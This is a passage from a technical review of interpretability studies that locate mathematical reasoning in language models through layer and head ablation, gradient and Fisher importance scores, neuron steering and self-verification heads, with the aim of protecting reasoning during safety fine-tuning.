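The comparison with TriviaQA also doesn't control for the number of steps in an answer. A maths solution takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil it, while a trivia answer may be a single name. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the chance of getting any step right from 100% to 90%. Accuracy then falls by 10% on one-step questions but by 65% on ten-step solutions, because $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. These drops are similar to the reported ones, so removing a layer could do the same damage per step on both tasks and still make the layer look specialised for mathematics. One-step arithmetic questions and long non-mathematical tasks would be better controls.

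Nepal and colleagues also grouped the token vectors at each layer into clusters and compared them with the clusters at the first layer. On maths text, the clusters changed most at layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, which include the critical layers. The researchers describe this analysis, which used one long prompt per task, as exploratory. Removal experiments and analyses of a model's internal vectors don't always identify the same layers. In a bracket-matching task, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a direction did the most harm several layers before the layer where a classifier could read the relevant information most accurately.

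### New attention heads after reasoning training

Park and colleagues looked for changes at a finer scale, in individual attention heads. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

$$s_{uv}=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\bar g_v.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on a clean and a corrupted input. $L$ measures how far the model's predictions are from those on the clean input, and $\bar g_v$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to what $v$ receives, averaged over evenly spaced points between the two inputs. A high score means changing what $u$ passes to $v$ should change the prediction. The researchers keep the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, prune the weak ones and call the remainder a circuit. An emergent head is one that appears in the circuit after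 training but not in the circuit before it.

For a reasoning model, the clean prompt is a maths problem followed by an opening typical of that model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt has an opening in the base model's style. For the base model, the two openings are swapped. Some emergent heads may therefore respond to the wording of the opening and have little to do with mathematics.

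The base circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contained 56 heads. Distillation produced 32 emergent heads and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced 34, while GRPO on the same problems produced 19. During supervised training, about half of the emergent heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of emergent heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that keeps only useful heads. Part of the difference may be due to the learning rate, which was 40 times higher in the supervised run than in the main GRPO run. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many more heads and spread them more widely.

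Park and colleagues tested whether the emergent heads matter by zeroing about five to ten at a time. They did the same with heads found only in the base model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA. The table gives percentage scores for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

| Model | Heads zeroed | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
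| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | base model only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | base model only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, zeroing the emergent heads lowered all four scores, but zeroing the base model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, zeroing the emergent heads lowered only the AMC score. The apparent gain of 13.3 points on AIME24 is four problems out of 30, so it may be mostly noise. Real gains are possible, though, and *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches for small sets of heads whose removal improves accuracy.

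The comparison has no random heads, so it is unclear whether removing five to ten arbitrary heads would have done similar damage. Park and colleagues also tried mean ablation in a pilot test on the smaller model. Removing either five emergent heads or five base-model heads lowered its AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, so the two groups had nearly the same effect. This is weak evidence that the emergent heads are reasoning-critical.

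*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has stronger controls. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating a set of arithmetic features in a model trained by reinforcement learning lowered GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% and MATH-500 accuracy from 20.8% to 11.7%. Ablating a placebo set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and ablating the arithmetic features had almost no effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is good evidence that the arithmetic features have a specific role in arithmetic, but they are patterns of activation rather than weights, so a developer could not freeze them directly.

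### Do new heads contradict stable layers?

Nepal and colleagues say that post-training preserves existing structures, while Park and colleagues say that it creates new functional heads. Their measurements are compatible, because a layer can remain just as important while different heads inside it take over the work, and removing the whole layer would not reveal that change. Park and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the heads in the base circuit, and all of its MLPs, remained in the circuit after distillation.

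Their results also cast doubt on how new the emergent heads are. They identified the heads that emerged during GRPO on GSM8K, then halved those heads' outputs in the original model, before any such training. Its AIME24 score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its MATH score rose from 56% to 63%. Halving the outputs of unused heads should have changed very little. A head may therefore count as emergent because its score crossed a threshold, even though the model was already using it.

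Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Removing layer 23 severely damaged its performance in mathematics, while zeroing its emergent heads lowered only one of four scores, by 3.6 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and a layer is much larger than a few heads. Still, the evidence in this model is far stronger for a pre-existing critical layer than for newly emerged critical heads.

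A direct test would remove the same heads $H$ before and after training and compare the losses:

$$E(H)=\big[M(\theta_1)-M(\theta_1\setminus H)\big]-\big[M(\theta_0)-M(\theta_0\setminus H)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the benchmark score, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after reasoning training, and $\setminus H$ means that the heads in $H$ are removed. If $E(H)$ is clearly larger for the emergent heads than for random heads in the same layers, the model depends more on the emergent heads after reasoning training than it did before.

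### Backup components

Ablation can hide a component's importance when later layers compensate for its removal, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the hydra effect in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed more to the answer and partly compensated for the removed layer. Most other attention layers hardly changed.

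Rushing and Nanda measured the same effect for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. This self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

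Self-repair may sometimes help with parameter protection, since a model that can compensate for losing a head may also compensate for modest damage to it during safety training. But safety training can change both the head and its backup, which ablating one component at a time doesn't test. Ablating components in pairs or groups would test this, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

A component's role can also depend on how hard the problem is. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees. On short paths, the attention heads after the first layer worked backwards from the goal, one step per layer. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers behaved differently, and the model also used a simpler fallback rule. A developer who locates critical heads using only easy problems could misjudge what those heads do on hard ones.

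### Removal is not the same as a small change

Ablation shows that a model needs a component in its current state. Safety fine-tuning makes a different kind of change, usually a small one spread over many weights. For a small change $\delta$, the effect on the reasoning score is approximately

$$M(\theta_0+\delta)-M(\theta_0)\approx g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of a smooth version of the score and $H$ now stands for the matrix of its second derivatives. The effect depends on the direction of the change and on how sharply the score responds near the current weights. Zeroing a layer moves its weights all the way to zero, far outside the range of this approximation.

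A component can be essential even if small changes to it have no effect. Suppose a later step works whenever the component's output exceeds 1, and the output is currently 10. Removing the component breaks the step, but lowering its output to 9 does not. Conversely, a component may output so little on maths problems that removing it has no effect, but safety training may then change it so that it pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. Protecting only the components that ablation identifies as important would not prevent this change.

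The closest direct test of whether localisation shows where to intervene comes from research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations around one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They then edited one layer's weights to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers.

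The layers where the fact seemed to be stored were not the best places to change it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried erasing or strengthening facts, and tested other editing methods, including fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move. Localisation explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in these tests. Locating facts by zeroing activations led to the same conclusion. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have built up.

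If reasoning works in a similar way, safety training could disrupt it by changing layers that appear unimportant when ablated. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments used short factual prompts and two older models, and measured how well an edit changed its target. Protecting parameters depends on where an update does unintended damage, which could follow a different pattern.

Researchers can only find out whether freezing a layer helps by training with it frozen, not by removing it. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports such a test in a different kind of model, one that learns to fill in missing words. Temporarily training the model to predict the next word instead improved its later performance, giving an average score of 61.6%. Freezing the lowest eight layers during that phase reduced the score to 59.3%, while freezing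 the middle layers left it at 61.2%. This suggests that the improvement depended on changes in the low layers. But transplanting the trained low layers into a model that had not gone through that phase produced a worse model than either original, because the other layers had adapted to different low layers.

The same difficulty would affect the shortcut of studying the safety tax by putting the original layer 23 back into a safety-trained model and checking whether its mathematical performance recovers. A recovery would make changes to that layer a likely cause of the loss. If performance didn't recover, freezing the layer from the start could still have helped, because the restored layer might no longer fit the layers around it.

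## Evidence from gradient, Fisher and activation scores

Ablation is practical for a few dozen layers or a few hundred heads, but a model has billions of weights, too many to test by removing each one and rerunning a benchmark. An importance score replaces those experiments with one calculation from the gradients or activations on a calibration set. Most masks start from such scores, but the scores are only estimates, and different formulas can pick out different weights.

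### Four scores for a single weight

Let $w$ be one weight and $g_k$ the gradient of the model's loss on calibration problem $k$ with respect to that weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as $w$ increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so a straight-line estimate of the effect on the average loss over $N$ problems is $-w$ times the average gradient. The gradient-times-weight score is the size of that estimate:

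$$I_{\text{gw}}=\Big|\,w\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N g_k\Big|.$$

A simpler score ignores the size of the weight and looks only at how strongly the loss responds to it. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, use the mean absolute gradient,

$$I_{\text{abs}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N |g_k|.$$

Fisher information squares the gradients instead. Xue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FISH-Tuning*, start from the full definition, a matrix with one row and one column per weight:

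$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

For a model with 7 billion weights this matrix would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers keep only the diagonal, one number per weight. That discards all information about how weights work together, including cases where only the sum of two weights matters. The exact definition also requires the model to write its own answers $y$. The empirical version uses the answers in the dataset, and its diagonal is the average squared gradient:

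$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N g_k^2.$$

Using the dataset's answers saves time but makes the score depend on their style. A correct solution can produce large gradients that have little to do with mathematics if the model assigns low probability to its wording.

The fourth score needs no gradients. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, borrow it from Wanda, a pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring weights to make a model smaller. For the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a matrix, it is

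$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the tokens of a text. A small weight can score highly if its input is large. The calculation needs only forward passes, the ordinary runs that produce text, and so takes much less memory than computing gradients.

The table shows all four scores for two invented weights on two calibration problems. The last score is the sum of the results for the two problems.

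| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Input norm on the two problems | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 |
| Gradient on the two problems | −0.2, −0.2 | 1.0, −0.8 |
| Gradient times weight | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Weight times input norm | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Gradient times weight and weight times input norm both rank weight A first, while the other two scores rank weight B first. Removing A should raise the loss by about 0.4 on each problem, while removing B should hardly matter because B is already close to zero. But if training increased both weights by 0.05, the change in A would shift the loss by only 0.01 on each problem, while the change in B would shift it by 0.05 on one problem and by 0.04 in the opposite direction on the other. B's effects nearly cancel when averaged. Squaring the gradients before averaging prevents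 this, which matters in a trained model because training has already pushed the average gradient of many weights close to zero.

Since safety fine-tuning mostly makes small changes, the mean absolute gradient and the Fisher score seem better suited to protecting parameters. The Fisher score is also the usual choice for $c_i$ in a weighted penalty.

### Maths weights minus general weights

Christ and colleagues describe their work, published in October 2024, as the first study of parameter importance for mathematical reasoning in language models. Their method, MathNeuro, scores every attention and MLP weight twice with the Wanda formula. One set of scores comes from maths problems (GSM8K or the harder MATH), the other from a general dataset, either RACE, a test of reading comprehension, or MMLU. In each layer they take the top $K$ percent of weights for each dataset and keep the ones that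 only the maths list contains:

$$T_{\text{math}}=\mathrm{TopK}_{\text{math}}\setminus\mathrm{TopK}_{\text{non-math}}.$$

They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Llama 3. For each model they drew 500 calibration examples from each dataset, set the selected weights to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems, on RACE and on MMLU. They repeated this five times with new calibration examples.

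In all five models, pruning the selected weights eliminated GSM8K performance. RACE and MMLU scores fell only about as much as they did after removing the same number of random weights. Without the subtraction step, pruning the top maths weights destroyed general abilities too. LAPE, an existing method that selects neurons by how often they are active, gave inconsistent results across models.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked best with the top 15% of weights in each layer. Removing the weights that also scored highly on the general dataset left 1.5% of the model when that dataset was MMLU and 1.8% when it was RACE, so most of the weights that score highly on maths also score highly on ordinary text.

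Pruning weights selected on GSM8K also removed performance on MATH, MathQA and EGSM, another set of grade-school problems, while scores on five general-language and non-mathematical reasoning tests mostly held up. These controls are better than a single trivia test, but RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice and don't require a long written solution as GSM8K does. In a sample output, the pruned model could no longer write a workable chain of thought for a maths problem, so some of the damage may be to step-by-step writing in general. However, performance was also lost on MathQA, which is multiple-choice, and this suggests that the answer format does not explain the whole effect.

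Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected weights by multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points (4–17% in relative terms) and MATH accuracy by a relative 5–35%, while RACE and MMLU scores were unchanged. This is weaker evidence than the pruning result because the standard error of a score near 50% on 200 problems is 3.5 points. They also searched for the multiplier and the value of $K$ that worked best, and scaling random weights helped in some models.

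MathNeuro's scoring formula limits which weights it can find. A weight's size is the same on both datasets, so the ratio of its two scores depends only on how large its input is on maths text compared with general text. Suppose the cutoff is 1.0 on both datasets, and one input has a norm of 5 on maths and 4 on general text. A weight of 0.22 on that input scores 1.1 on maths and 0.88 on general text, so it counts as maths-specific. A weight of 0.5 on the same input contributes more to the maths, but it scores 2.5 and 2.0, so MathNeuro excludes it for passing both cutoffs. The method therefore selects weights that score just above the maths cutoff, on inputs that are more active in maths.

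This suits a study of what is specific to mathematics, but is less suited to protecting reasoning. Safety training that damages a weight shared by maths and general text will lower the maths score too, so a mask built from $T_{\text{math}}$ would leave many of the weights needed for maths unprotected. Masking the whole maths list would protect them, but leave fewer weights for learning refusals.

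The selected weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and Christ and colleagues conclude that the model encodes mathematics throughout. This is weak evidence against the few critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found, because MathNeuro takes the same top percentage of weights from every layer, which largely produces an even spread regardless of what the layers do. A count of selected weights also does not show how much damage removing each layer's share on its own would do.

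Later work has applied the idea of subtracting general-purpose components to other units, such as neurons in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. Ablating arithmetic features in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* hardly changed MMLU scores, which supports the narrower claim that some machinery for arithmetic is separable from general knowledge. MathNeuro's pruning and scaling tests did not include a model trained to write long chains of thought, so their results may not carry over to one.

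### Neurons that differ between right and wrong solutions

MathNeuro's scores do not depend on whether the model solves the calibration problems. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, instead compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, their score is

$$S(l,i)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\big[\mu(a_i^l,p_k^+)-\mu(a_i^l,p_k^-)\big],$$

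where $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ are a correct and an incorrect solution, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation over all the tokens in a solution. This score applies to whole neurons, so it has no value for weights A and B in the table above.

Dong and colleagues then discard every neuron whose average activation has the same sign in correct and incorrect solutions. They would drop a neuron that averages 0.9 in correct solutions and 0.5 in incorrect ones, despite its score of 0.4, but keep one that averages 0.1 and −0.1, which scores only 0.2. Of the remaining neurons, they select the 50 with the largest absolute scores, about 0.03% of the neurons in Qwen3-1.7B.

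To test these neurons, they steer the model by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of each selected neuron's score to its activation at every token. They steer only when a small classifier predicts from the prompt's activations that the model will fail. The calibration set for the AIME tests was 15 problems with four correct and four incorrect solutions each. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and AIME-Extend contains further AIME problems. The last column uses the 50 neurons selected with the AIME calibration set.

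| Benchmark | Problems | Unsteered | Steered | Extra problems solved | Steered with AIME neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 23 | 47.8 | 60.9 | 3 | same |
| AIME-25 | 22 | 40.9 | 54.5 | 3 | same |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 8 | same |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 4 | 71.4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 8 | 87.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 10 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 3 | 80.5 |
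| MBPP | 378 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 13 | 72.8 |

The paper's abstract highlights two gains of about 13 points, each of which amounts to three more problems solved. The consistency of the gains across benchmarks is better evidence than the size of any one gain, though the researchers searched for the best steering strength between 0.1 and 0.3, which tends to favour steering. Neurons chosen on competition maths also transferred to code, where they worked at least as well as neurons chosen on code.

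Steering 50 random neurons lowered the scores to 34.8% on AIME-24 and 27.3% on AIME-25, so the choice of neurons seems to matter. The sign rule has less support. Choosing the 50 neurons with the largest differences, without applying the rule, led to one fewer correct answer on AIME-24, two fewer on AIME-25 and three fewer on AIME-Extend.

Most of these results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Dong and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, with the random sampling that its developers recommend, and averaged four runs. Steering raised AIME-24 from 60.9% to 62.0% and AIME-25 from 75.0% to 76.1%, which is within the variation between runs. With greedy decoding, the same model had gained 8.7 and 13.6 points, respectively. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from repairing errors that greedy decoding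 causes. Steering also no longer improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model's AIME-25 score when the prompt left out the phrase "Let's think step by step".

It is also unclear what the selected neurons respond to. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so the topic cannot explain the difference between them. Length or repetition could, since wrong solutions are often longer. However, steering did not make the answers consistently longer or shorter, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the neurons respond only to length.

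Steering does not test whether the model needs these neurons. Each neuron writes to the residual stream through its column of the down matrix, so adding $\alpha S'$ to a layer's activations, where $S'$ holds the scores of the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere, adds the fixed vector $\alpha W_{\text{down}}S'$ to the stream. Other neurons could produce nearly the same vector. Dong and colleagues call their neurons reasoning-critical, but supporting that claim would require a removal experiment, with random neurons and a non-reasoning task as controls.

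### Fisher masks and the speed of learning

Xue and colleagues used Fisher scores to decide which weights to train. An earlier method, FISH Mask, trains only the original model weights with the highest empirical Fisher scores. Their method, FISH-Tuning, applies the same selection to the entries of LoRA's two thin matrices and leaves the model's original weights frozen. For GSM8K, they computed the scores on 256 training problems and compared three masks of equal size: the highest-scoring weights, random weights, and the lowest-scoring weights, which they call the reversed mask.

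On Qwen2.5-7B, the Fisher mask did best when few weights could change, followed by the random mask and then the reversed mask. With only 1% of the LoRA weights trainable, the model came close to its final accuracy after one pass through the data with the Fisher mask and after about seven with the random mask. With the reversed mask, accuracy stayed at zero through all ten passes. As the share of trainable weights shrank, accuracy hardly declined with the Fisher mask but dropped sharply with the other two. Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, gave similar results.

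Xue and colleagues give exact figures for a comparable experiment on six language-understanding tasks with BERT, an older and much smaller model. With 1% of the LoRA weights trainable, the average scores were 71.8 for the Fisher mask, 66.1 for the random mask and 61.9 for the reversed mask. With half of them trainable, the scores were 75.5, 74.4 and 72.2, so the choice of weights mattered much less.

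This is good evidence that Fisher scores identify the weights through which a model can learn a task quickly. Moving a weight with a large gradient changes the loss a lot per unit, while training only weights with gradients near zero makes almost no progress. The result doesn't show that the selected weights already store a mathematical skill, because the experiment measured how fast accuracy rose when these weights changed. A protection experiment would hold them fixed, train the model on something else, and measure how much maths accuracy remained. The two measurements are related, since a weight that maths training can use efficiently is also one where an unrelated update of the same size could disturb maths, but none of these runs tested that link.

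Fisher scores also did no better than a simpler rule in one comparison. LoRI freezes one of the two LoRA matrices and selects weights in the other by magnitude. Across five mask sizes on Qwen2.5-7B, LoRI averaged 78.5 and FISH-Tuning, which uses Fisher scores, averaged 78.1, with each method ahead at some sizes. The advantage of a Fisher-based mask over a random one therefore does not show that gradient information is necessary.

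### Does reasoning sit in weights with small gradients?

Selecting weights by Fisher score assumes that weights with large gradients are important. Yang and colleagues claim that reasoning is an exception because it "predominantly resides in parameter regions with low gradient sensitivity". Their aim is model merging, which combines separately trained models by adding up their weight changes, without further training.

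They first compared gradients in ordinary models with gradients in reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each attention matrix, they computed the nuclear norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its singular values and measures its overall size. The reasoning models had clearly smaller gradients. However, this comparison does not show which weights matter for reasoning, because a model that has already learned to write long solutions will tend to have small gradients on such text in all its weights.

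Their second test is more direct. Let $\tau_r=\theta_r-\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the difference between a reasoning model and its base model. They add part of this difference to the base model,

$$\theta'=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau_r\odot M,$$

where the mask $M$ selects the 10%, 5% or 1% of weights with either the lowest or the highest mean absolute gradients. With the lowest-gradient 10% added, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.2% on GSM8K, and with a smaller share it scored 70.8%. Adding the highest-gradient changes made performance collapse. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

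Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability lies in the low-gradient weights, but their results also fit another explanation. Changing low-gradient weights hardly affects the loss, so adding those changes may leave the base model much as it was, and Qwen2.5-7B could already solve many grade-school problems. How much of the 83.2% came from the added changes depends on the base model's own score. Changing high-gradient weights has strong effects, and moving a tenth of all weights to their new values while leaving the rest at their old ones can break a computation that needs both groups. On this reading, the collapse shows that changes to the high-gradient weights damage the model most.

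The merged models partly support the original claim. Yang and colleagues merged a safety-tuned model with the lowest-gradient 5% of the reasoning changes, excluding any weights also selected for safety. At 7 billion parameters, the merged model's accuracy on AIME24 was 33.3%, compared with 13.3% for the safety-tuned model and 60.0% for the full reasoning model. The corresponding scores were 46.7%, 20.0% and 63.3% at 14 billion parameters, and 56.7%, 23.3% and 73.3% at 32 billion. Changes to low-gradient weights thus seem to carry some reasoning ability, although the 7-billion-parameter merged model scored lower than the safety-tuned one on MATH-500 (69.4% against 74.0%).

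A comparison with a random 5% of the reasoning changes would show whether low gradients matter or whether any small, scattered share would work. The nearest baseline, a merging method called DARE, keeps a random share of the changes but enlarges them to make up for the ones it drops. It would also help to reset the low-gradient weights of a reasoning model to their base values. If the model's reasoning stayed intact, it could not depend on the changes to those weights.

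The results of FISH-Tuning (Xue and colleagues) and ReasonAny (Yang and colleagues) also conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers compute gradients at different times. FISH-Tuning scores weights before training on the task, when a large gradient marks a weight that training can use. ReasonAny scores them after reasoning training. By then, a weight that training changed a lot may have a small gradient because the model already fits the calibration problems, so a low score does not mean that the weight was unimportant in learning to reason.

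ReasonAny does not justify freezing low-gradient weights instead of high-gradient ones during safety fine-tuning. By definition, changing low-gradient weights slightly from their current values does little harm to performance on the calibration task. Leaving the high-gradient weights trainable would expose the model to the kind of damage that made the merged models collapse. The study does suggest testing the choice by comparing masks of high-gradient, low-gradient and random weights.

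### How stable the rankings are

A developer would compute the scores once, on a small calibration set, and then rely on them throughout safety training. Christ and colleagues tested how much the choice of calibration examples matters in Llama 3.2 1B. With 100 or more examples, the parameters selected using two random samples from the same datasets overlapped by roughly 95% or more. Even a single maths problem and a single general text gave a useful selection, though pruning then did more harm to the model's general abilities.

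Part of this agreement comes from the formula, because the factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every sample. Two rankings would therefore be similar even if the inputs contained little information about mathematics. Gradient and Fisher scores have no such fixed factor and could vary more. To see how much of the stability comes from the data, one could rank the weights by size alone and measure how far that ranking overlaps with the others.

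MathNeuro's scores involve no randomness once the examples are fixed, whereas those of Dong and colleagues depend on which correct and incorrect solutions the model samples. Xue and colleagues used one seed throughout, so small gaps between their masks, such as the 0.4-point difference from LoRI, are not convincing, though the large gaps are.

Most of the evidence on difficulty concerns transfer from hard problems to easy ones. Neurons chosen on AIME worked on GSM8K, but Dong and colleagues did not report the reverse, which would matter to a developer who has only easy calibration problems. Their method also needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it cannot use problems that the model always solves or always fails. When Christ and colleagues pruned the weights that MathNeuro chose on GSM8K, the effect transferred to the harder MATH. In the scaling tests, the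 smaller models did best on GSM8K with a multiplier of about 1.1, but on MATH any multiplier above 1.05 did not help or did harm. Even weights that matter on both benchmarks may therefore tolerate less change on harder problems, and a limit set by testing on GSM8K could be too loose for competition mathematics.

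## Evidence on backtracking and self-verification

Most importance scores average over all the tokens of a solution, so they can miss weights that matter at only a few points in it. Backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another) and self-verification (checking an intermediate result or a candidate answer) help distinguish reasoning models, and both appear at only a few points. A model that lost either behavior during safety training might still be able to do each step of a long problem but get the answer wrong.

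*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote almost twice as many sentences per response (27.6 against 14.4) and spent a larger share of them on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Both groups spent similar shares on restating the problem and on deduction.

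### Labelling a chain of thought

The easiest way to find backtracking is to search for keywords. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, measured backtracking by the share of words in a chain of thought that are "wait" or "hmm". Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o split each chain into passages and give each one of six labels, such as deduction, uncertainty or backtracking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, had GPT-5 sort the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. *First Try Matters* (2025) counts everything after the first candidate answer as reflection, so it excludes any backtracking before that answer.

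Ward and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the keyword "wait" and GPT-4o's labels for backtracking. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and 65% of all the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained the word. When the researchers read the "wait" sentences, they judged about 83% to be backtracking. Their figure was higher partly because GPT-4o had labelled some of these sentences as uncertainty. Backtracking occurred in fewer than 2% of sentences, so even a low rate of labelling errors can distort a count.

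### Self-verification in the CountDown task

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on a single task, CountDown, with rewards for a correct answer and for the right format. In CountDown, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The trained model always lists its attempts and marks each one "(this works)" or, if the target is 28, "(not 28)". This regularity let the researchers examine the activations at the exact token where the model is about to give its verdict.

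The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict from the residual stream whether an attempt had succeeded. Its accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. Each probe gives one direction for valid results and one for invalid results. In every layer, the researchers picked the 50 MLP neurons whose output vectors (columns of the down matrix) were closest to each direction, about 0.9% of all neurons. Many of these vectors promote words that fit their direction, such as "exactly" and "correctly" for valid results, or the Chinese for "failed" and "impossible" for invalid ones.

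When the model had found a correct solution, switching off only the "valid" neurons in the second half of the network did not change its verdict. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures), but "this" was still the most likely next token. Switching off the "invalid" neurons as well had a larger effect. Inactive neurons in this model have slightly negative activations, so a neuron that normally promotes "failed" pushes the output slightly towards success when it is inactive.

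Attention heads mattered more. The CountDown prompt includes the target number, so a head can check a result by attending to that number. Lee and colleagues searched for heads that placed at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just reached it. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads and call them previous-token heads, because such heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. On 300 problems that the model had solved and confirmed, they zeroed the output matrices of these heads each time the model was due to give a verdict. In nearly every case, the model rejected its correct solution and kept searching.

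Turning off just three heads, all in layer 17, had the same effect. To find them, the researchers used the weights alone to calculate how strongly each of the 33 heads would activate the "valid" neurons, then turned off the highest-scoring heads one by one. With all three off, most of these neurons' activations fell to around zero or below. The researchers also repeated each test on five random sets of equally many heads, a control that Park and colleagues' ablations of emergent heads lacked.

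The experiment measured whether the model accepts correct answers, so a model that answered "not" to everything would count as a complete success for the intervention. The result therefore cannot distinguish a broken comparison from a general bias towards rejection. The three heads are also not unique, since other scoring rules produced other small sets of heads whose removal disabled verification. If removing either of two sets breaks verification, then freezing only one still lets safety training break it through the other.

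Lee and colleagues repeated the interventions on two models without CountDown training, giving each five worked examples in the prompt. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, removing the 33 heads again disrupted verification almost every time, counting cases where the model later recovered, but removing the three heads worked less often. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, they lowered the attention threshold to 5% because the prompts were longer, and 552 of 1,920 heads met it. The smallest set they report as having a near-perfect effect contained 351 heads. With these removed, the model usually called the correct solution wrong, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself.

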